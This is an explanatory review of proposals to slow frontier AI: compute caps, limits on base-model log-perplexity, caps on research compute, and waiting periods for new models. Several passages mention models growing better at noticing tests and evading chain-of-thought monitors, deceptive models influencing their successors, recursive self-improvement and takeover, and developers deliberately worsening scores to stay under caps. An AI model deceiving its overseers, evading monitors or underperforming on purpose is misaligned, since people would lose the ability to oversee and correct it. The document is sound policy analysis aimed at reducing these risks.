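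If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty article on AI training. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP more. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a country would have to submit the training code and an estimate of the compute. The run would be approved if the treaty's agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend this deadline. The agency could also pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. The treaty's council could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars by a two-thirds vote, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP.

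### What a cap of 10^24 would allow

At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 120N², so capping C at 10^24 allows a model of about 91 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. At 1,040 tokens per parameter, the median that Huang and colleagues found for small models, the same cap allows about 13 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B would fit under the cap but would need approval. MIRI estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Those figures are four and five times the cap, and the figure for Llama 3.1-405B is 38 times the cap.

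Existing models above the cap would therefore become unusually valuable. The strongest lawful system under the treaty would probably be an old frontier model with new post-training, and new models might not match it for some years.

MIRI's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites should make a secret training run very slow. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second and would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI gives 730 days, which implies that each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second. An H100 can do that only at its full speed with 16-bit numbers, or at half its speed with less precise 8-bit numbers. A rule that counts FLOP has to specify whether low-precision and high-precision operations count the same, because chips can perform about twice as many low-precision operations in the same time.

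The cap is much easier to break inside a large data centre. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and 100,000 would reach it in about seven hours. Inspectors at a large site would have to count the chips and monitor their use almost continuously.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from less compute. Effective compute adjusts for this by asking how much compute the same result would have taken with the methods of a chosen starting year. If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, a cap C admits this much effective compute after t years:

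$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times g^{t}$$

If the effective compute from each FLOP triples every year (g = 3), a fixed cap allows 27 times as much effective compute after three years. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then be equivalent to a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the cap was set, which is not far short of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B. With g = 6, the factor is 216.

To keep the restriction equally strict, a regulator would have to cut the cap by the same factor. At 3× a year, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. At 6× a year, it would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^21, below the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. Small runs are the hardest to detect, so checking compliance would get harder as the cap fell.

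The usual estimate of about 3× a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Their uncertainty range, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to between 1.8× and 5.3× a year. Over three years, a cap would loosen sixfold at the low end of that range and almost 150-fold at the high end. MIRI thinks more recent data show a trend much faster than 3×. These rates describe years in which researchers had more computing power every year and nobody restricted their work, and a cap might itself slow the trend.

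### Would a cap slow the algorithms?

Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, so a cap might also slow algorithmic progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a co-author of MIRI's treaty proposal, examined how much computing power researchers have needed in the past. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from the three earlier models they were built on. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including those in side experiments, and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

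The amounts of compute are small. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips, or 1/25,000 of MIRI's cap. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to show that they worked. A few still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

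Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various caps. Limiting researchers to the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The study could underestimate or overestimate how much compute it takes to find an idea. Published papers describe the experiments that worked, so the total including failures could be much higher. Testing an idea at full scale also often takes more compute, and leading companies keep many of their methods secret. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and might look for ideas that need less of it to test. The study also leaves out post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress.

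A cap on training compute may slow algorithmic progress more in future. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be around 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett thinks caps at that level could slow progress. But he was considering a limit on all the compute a researcher uses in a given period. MIRI's cap applies to each training run, so a laboratory could still run any number of small experiments, and the cap would slow algorithmic progress less than the limit he considered. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence and have inspectors check that approved runs use only permitted methods. These measures are far more intrusive than counting FLOP, but without them the cap would probably not stay effective.

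### Compute is a loose guide to danger

The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and the proxy is getting worse as developers use more compute outside pretraining. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that a model can gain ability after training by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times. In his illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. He does not measure that hundredfold gap, but the direction is right, and he finds that the European threshold and the repealed American order both ignore compute used after training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that developers use about four times as much compute to run models as to train them, and recommends including inference in any measure of a system's capability. Such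 a measure would be awkward for a rule that applies before training, because a developer cannot know then how much compute its customers will use when they run the model.

Reinforcement learning also makes the old rules less effective, because a developer just below a cap could gain more from it than from a slightly larger pretraining run. It requires less communication between chips than pretraining, so it is easier to spread over several sites. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is a sensible response to some of these problems. That is a tenth of the limit on a whole run, but it is still generous because post-training can achieve a lot with a fraction of that compute.

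The Commission can make up for these weaknesses by designating a dangerous model that falls below its threshold. MIRI's proposal has only a partial substitute, the power to pause monitored runs, and runs below 10^22 FLOP are not monitored.

### Revising the number

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, and people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months. Regulators should raise a threshold if it is meant to pick out the few most advanced models and more developers are passing it, but lower it if it is meant to catch every model with a given ability and algorithms are improving. The AI Act combines the two purposes by using 10^25 FLOP to identify models that match the most advanced ones, so over time the case for raising it will probably be stronger.

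The Commission must adjust its threshold when technology requires it, and can do so without a new law. Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and counting rules every three to six months. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad tests of ability to set the new threshold. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model, an expert panel would lower the threshold to match. The idea is sound, but developers can train a model to do well on known tests, and the resulting higher scores would lower the threshold for everyone. In MIRI's draft treaty, a technical secretariat could change the limits. This would be faster than renegotiating the treaty, but governments would have to trust a small body with a very important decision.

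### When to lift a cap

A permanent cap would also block the benefits of safe AI, so most proposed caps are temporary. Scher and colleagues would lift the cap only after researchers had built a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their other conditions include expert agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

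Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how such a condition could be written. He surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and none states the circumstances in which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a country can leave.

Finke judges possible conditions for lifting a compute cap by whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties. He gives most weight to the first, but the conditions that are easiest to verify tend to track risk poorly. A fixed end date, for example, is clear but not tied to safety, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents is only weak evidence about stronger models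 that nobody has been allowed to build, and someone who wanted the cap to stay could cause an accident. A panel of experts could judge the risk more directly, but governments may not accept its view of which risks matter most.

He would postpone the question with a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end. This is more realistic than asking governments to settle the science before they sign, but it leaves a real chance that the cap ends because negotiations fail rather than because AI has become safer.

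Finke accepts that a compute cap alone would not pause progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving. At 3× a year, these improvements would increase effective compute 243-fold over the five-year term, so a 10^24 FLOP training run at the end would be equivalent to a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the beginning. Unless the treaty also restricted research or lowered the cap during the term, the cap would lose most of its effect before the organisation decided to lift it.

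Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the treaty suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have roughly that long to respond.

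## Limits on how well a base model predicts

As algorithms improve, developers can train better models under a fixed cap on training compute. If they instead agreed not to train a base model that predicts text better than a set level, better algorithms would only let them reach that level with less compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, who considers predictive performance a better measure than compute alone for much the same reason.

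### Scoring a prediction

A base model gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a tester takes "held-out" text, which the model did not see in training, and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The tester then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). The average is the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss:

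$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here n is the number of tokens scored, and p is the probability the model gave to token x_i, given the tokens before it. In Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", a model might give "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 40% and "chocolate" 5%. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and their average, L, is 2.07. Lower values of L are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0. Perplexity is e^L, here about 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

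A developer can only forecast this score before a training run, but it can measure the score during the run and stop at the cap.

### OpenAI's proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki argued that most of a model's abilities come from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw those abilities out. He wants developers to adopt log-perplexity as a common measure of progress, and he published OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5, even though competitors can use them to see where OpenAI stands. The table converts some of these scores into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean, e^−L, where L is the log-perplexity).

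| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI links with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | New abilities, not yet known |

The mathematics result seems to have impressed Pachocki most. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year before it upgraded to the model at 0.76, which began answering long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki thinks AI research could make a similar jump, with many basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

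The 0.68 to 0.70 window is an extrapolation, and Pachocki does not know what abilities models in that window will have. He concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower score necessarily caused the jump in mathematics, since many other things were improving at the same time. The scores therefore give reason to expect surprises, but little help in choosing a safe level for a cap.

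Pachocki wants developers to accept common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. He thinks some advances in monitoring would justify crossing a limit, and gives the example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour. He expects these monitors to become less reliable as models improve, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. He did not set a first limit or a date.

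On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each level, and the test at the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

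These are two different reasons for a limit. Better monitoring could satisfy Pachocki's condition, but a limit relative to people might remain even after researchers had solved alignment. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but it is a poor one for this purpose because no log-perplexity score corresponds to human intelligence. Comparing models with people would require other tests, which the statement does not specify. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the statement also omits where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

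### How soon a cap would matter

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity scores. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and under five months at the newer one.

The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the drop is mostly the company catching up, and a few larger training runs could account for the rest. OpenAI similarly attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing the research. Both explanations make the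 curve weaker evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. Negotiators would still have little time, because catching up can take a company past a proposed cap as easily as any other kind of progress.

### The unknown floor

Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki sees in log-perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Log-perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, and it misses progress made outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

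A floor exists because some text is unpredictable. No model could always guess the name a programmer will choose for a new file, for example. A model's score is the sum of this floor, E, and its avoidable error:

$$L = E + \text{avoidable error}$$

Suppose a model's score improves from 0.80 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.60, the model has eliminated half of its avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.30, it has eliminated only a fifth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, caps spaced 0.05 apart could permit a bigger jump in ability at each step, so the spacing would have to shrink, though nobody knows by how much.

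Log-perplexity isn't linked to any particular task, but this problem is easier to manage. A developer can test separately whether a model finds software flaws or helps with weapons, and Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements. The advantage of log-perplexity is that it might give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for.

### Comparing companies

The developer's tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, also affects the score. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Shorter tokens are easier to guess on average, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit on log-perplexity per token, even if they predicted the text no better.

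The usual correction is to count bits per byte. A byte is a unit of stored text, roughly one English letter, and the score no longer depends on where the tokeniser splits the words:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{b \ln 2}$$

Here b is the average number of bytes per token, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats, the unit of natural logarithms, into bits. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.80 nats per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes. Its loss per byte is 0.80 / (4.0 × 0.693), or 0.289 bits. Model B has a loss of 0.70 nats per token and its tokens average 3.2 bytes, which gives 0.316 bits per byte. B's loss per byte is about 9% higher than A's, so B is the worse predictor even though its loss per token is lower.

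A limit of 0.70 nats per token would hold B at its current level and let A improve to 0.252 bits per byte. It would also reward a company for switching to longer tokens, which would raise its loss per token without making the model any weaker. OpenAI employees quickly replied to such objections that the correction is easy, which is true, and that nobody had made a specific proposal yet. Davidmanheim complains that a good-faith proposal should not leave other companies to explain why the rule needs correcting.

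OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published scores on OpenAI's curve do not correct for the change. If the newer tokens are longer, uncorrected scores would understate the progress between those models.

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft compared its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's models by testing it on OpenAI's held-out data. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The numbers are comparable because both companies use the same tokeniser. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said companies with different tokenisers might have to report bits per byte. He also called for different test sets, since Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data was a special case.

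A shared test set scored per byte would therefore remove the differences in tokenisers and test text, but it would not show that the chosen text represents general ability. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 546 kinds of English text and code because a good score on one kind need not carry over to another. OpenAI's test set comes from its own codebase, and the company acknowledges that it is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, because recent models train more heavily on code.

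In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov scored open-weight models on three mixtures of data (web text, code and miscellaneous), all newer than the models' training data. Scores on the three mixtures correlated strongly, but scores on individual datasets did not always agree as well, so a regulator should use several datasets. It would also have to guard against developers making their scores worse on purpose. Developers normally gain from training on a test's answers, but a developer near a cap would gain from a worse score, and could get one by leaving text that resembles the test out of its training data.

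### Progress outside pretraining

A cap on log-perplexity does not limit what a company does with the finished base model. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. A cap just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have allowed most of that progress.

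To estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on how well base models predict, Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The formula predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, corrected for differences in tokenisers. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.

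Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result applies to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. His sample comes from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and post-training. Under a cap, they would move researchers and chips to post-training, so the slowdown would probably be smaller than his central estimate.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and he stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

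### Gaming and unused advances

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, assess a simple version of the cap, under which companies would not train any model with a lower log-perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would be good but less helpful than other ways of pacing AI, such as limits on the compute used for AI research or a waiting period before new models are deployed.

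They worry that a company could raise its score on purpose. A model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones probably exist. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be unclear even to an honest auditor. For instance, a company might have a good technical reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once, which could change its score.

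They also think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. That system could probably build stronger ones despite a cap on pretraining. If they are right, the cap might delay recursive self-improvement only briefly.

Another problem is that researchers would keep finding better pretraining algorithms that the cap stopped their company from using fully. A company that broke the agreement, or a country that stole the algorithms, could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem, and that the delay can still be worth having. They support the cap even in the form Pachocki stated, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, but would much prefer one that also restricts research on pretraining algorithms.

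## Limits on using compute and new models for AI research

A cap on training runs or base models does not restrict how a company does its research. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so progress can speed up even if training runs don't get larger. Some proposals therefore limit the research process, either by capping the computing power a company uses to make models more capable or by making the company wait before a new model can help with that work.

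### When AI does the research

The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Tom Davidson, who studies this at the non-profit Forethought Research, thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest innovations, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. If AI matched those researchers, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Each generation could design the next, causing a burst of progress called an "intelligence explosion". Estimates from interviews with AI researchers put the possible speed-up between 2-fold and 20-fold.

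METR's staff investigated Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks and reported in November 2026. Their main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the finding covers well-specified tasks, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

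An internal Anthropic review found that Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's research and development work, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. This means Claude can finish a complex task from a simple instruction, under human supervision. However, a version of Claude did the rating before people checked it.

Nobody knows whether the acceleration of AI research will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes that possibility seriously but thinks some people now wrongly treat it as the expected outcome, since a small change in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot.

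### Capping the share of compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research, the work that makes models more able. Dean and Larsen both work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down. Their plan starts with companies disclosing this share, because nobody can enforce the limit if only the company can measure it.

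The company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and what code or data it ran on. If an AI agent started the job, the log would link to that agent. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 projects outside capability research, picked at random, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would check all this. Once the figures were reliable, the company or a government could start lowering the share of compute used for capability research.

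The table shows their example of a company's compute before and after such a cut.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Under a cap on research compute, most of the compute taken from research would go to serving customers, which would earn the company money. This makes the cap much cheaper for the company than a rule that left the chips idle, although the company might use the extra revenue to buy more chips.

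A cap on a share also loosens as the company grows. Research compute after t years is

$$R(t) = s \times K \times g^{t}$$

where s is the permitted share, K is the company's total compute at the start, and g is the factor by which that total grows each year. Cutting s from 66% to 15% reduces research compute 4.4-fold. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have compute growing by about 180% a year, according to ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, which makes g equal to 2.8. At that rate the company would be back to its original amount of research compute in about 17 months. A regulator who wanted a lasting restriction would have to keep lowering the share.

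### An estimated delay of one year

In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The estimate assumes that the cap starts on time, weeks after they published the idea, and that companies comply. It also depends on how soon the explosion would otherwise come. The AI Futures Project's median forecast was that AI would outperform top experts at nearly all white-collar work by July 2027.

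As a rough check, the growth arithmetic implies that a 15% cap would leave a company's research compute about 17 months behind where it would otherwise have been. Progress also depends on people and what they already know, so it would plausibly be delayed by somewhat less than 17 months. The delay could be much shorter if good ideas need little compute to test, as Barnett found for many past innovations in pretraining.

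Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

### Which research counts

The cap works only if an auditor can tell capability research from other work, and many projects improve both capability and safety. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capability at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This rule makes it harder to relabel capability research as something else, but it would restrict some of the safety research that the delay is supposed to make time for.

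That research already gets little compute. Anthropic said it had recently put about 6% of its research compute into safety, according to Reporter.gr. The proportion is nearly the same in the example disclosure, where 4% of all compute goes to research with little effect on capability and 64% goes to capability research.

Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even with companies under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. They worry most about mislabelled projects and research on computers outside the audit. Hardware checks might help with the second problem. They would also like the figures to appear in financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

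*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to deter companies from labelling capability research as safety research. A company would have to publish nearly all the code and outputs from any compute it counted as safety research, so using that compute for capability research would give the results to its competitors. In the paper's example, at least 70% of compute would serve customers and at least 25% would go to this published research, leaving at most 5% for private capability research. The rule would need exceptions for safety work that is dangerous to publish, such as a study of how a model breaks into computers, and companies would probably fight hardest over these exceptions.

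### Waiting before a new model does research

A waiting period delays the use of a newly trained model in AI research but does not reduce the compute spent on that research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei asks for American legislation that includes such a period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

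Amodei reasons that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write code for filtering data, and few people would want to ban that. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. A waiting period, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, permits heavy use of AI in research but delays using each new model to develop the next.

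Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, so staff can study the new model and use it for safety research from the first day. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*).

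A law that made companies wait before using a new model for anything but safety testing would need to define when the wait starts. This is awkward because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting the clock for each checkpoint when the company files its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact parameters, so the company could not later swap in a different model. The required wait might be 10 days at first and later rise to 90.

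The company could keep training the model during the wait. Blocking training too would give the company a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and unused improvements in its algorithms would pile up. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model already causing damage.

### Why a 60-day wait gains about four months

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested a waiting period before new models can be used for AI research. They used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates how research accelerates as AI improves. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

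A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a company would need 120 days to develop its next model with the help of its old one, and the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Without a wait, the job takes 80 days. With a 60-day wait, the company does half the work with the old model and then finishes the other half in 40 days with the new one. The total is 100 days, so a 60-day wait has cost only 20 days. In general, the delay d from one wait is

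$$d = w\left(1 - \frac{v_{\text{old}}}{v_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

where w is the length of the wait and v is the speed of research with each model. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would cost 30 days. If the company had to stop all capability research during the wait, it would lose the full 60. The formula works as long as the wait ends before the company could finish the next model with the old one alone.

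The total delay can be longer than one wait because the company waits again after every new model. If six models each made research 1.5 times as fast, the total delay would be 120 days with a 60-day wait and 28 days with a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock's more detailed simulation gives totals in the same range.

In the results, making the wait 4.3 times as long makes the delay only 3.4 times as long. This is probably because a longer wait slows overall progress, so models improve less each day and each day of waiting means missing out on less improvement.

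### What the estimate depends on

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports similar results from the AI Futures Project's modelling. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These results don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's, because both come from the same group's modelling.

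Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might release a series of small updates and use each one immediately to build the next. annawang's design would make this harder by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. Small updates would then add up until one triggered a new wait.

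The forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts depends heavily on how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the judgment that makes experiments worth running. ronbodkin divides this into predicting which small-scale results will hold up at larger scale, and recognising whether a better score reflects a real improvement. The second skill is harder to train because there is often no quick test of the answer. In the AI Futures model, taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. When ronbodkin cut that rate to 0.5 for the second skill, the forecast moved from June 2027 to February 2029.

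That 20-month shift is far longer than any delay either team found from waiting 90 days or less. If research taste grew more slowly, each new model would add less speed, so each wait would delay the company by fewer days, but the company might go through more waits before reaching superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed a lot. Its updated *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. The figure of 126 days is therefore best read as "a few months", and only if research accelerates roughly as the model assumes.

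### Is a few months enough?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14-day rule so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He calculates that if Anthropic were six generations of Claude away from a model it could no longer control, the rule would delay that model by only 84 days (6 × 14), even if no progress happened during the waits. Gould and Bostock's model gives a delay of 37 days, less than half as long, because it assumes research continues during the waits. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

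In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock find that his proposed wait would gain far less than that. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and he expects caps on research compute to help more. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal.

Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can do so safely.

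A better defence of the wait is that it gives staff a chance to discover that a model is deceptive before it can influence its successor, a benefit the delay estimates leave out. This is a good reason to have some wait, but 14 days may be too short. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to find, such as ones that appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together.

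Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic checks the 14 days, and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work. Amodei himself warns in his essay against trusting self-regulation by big technology companies as a complete solution. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose could help, since an auditor could use them to check whether a company had used a new model in capability research too early. But applying the exemption for safety work requires the same difficult judgment as applying a compute cap.

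### Longer waits and other options

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a much longer wait, under which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months or more earlier. In January 2027, that would mean models from about April 2026 or before. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research work as recently as February 2026, so a company that went back that far could lose much of its recent speed-up.

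The simplest of four options proposed for the United States is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The pause needs little preparation, but it is proposed only as a stopgap. It would be an alternative to requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research.

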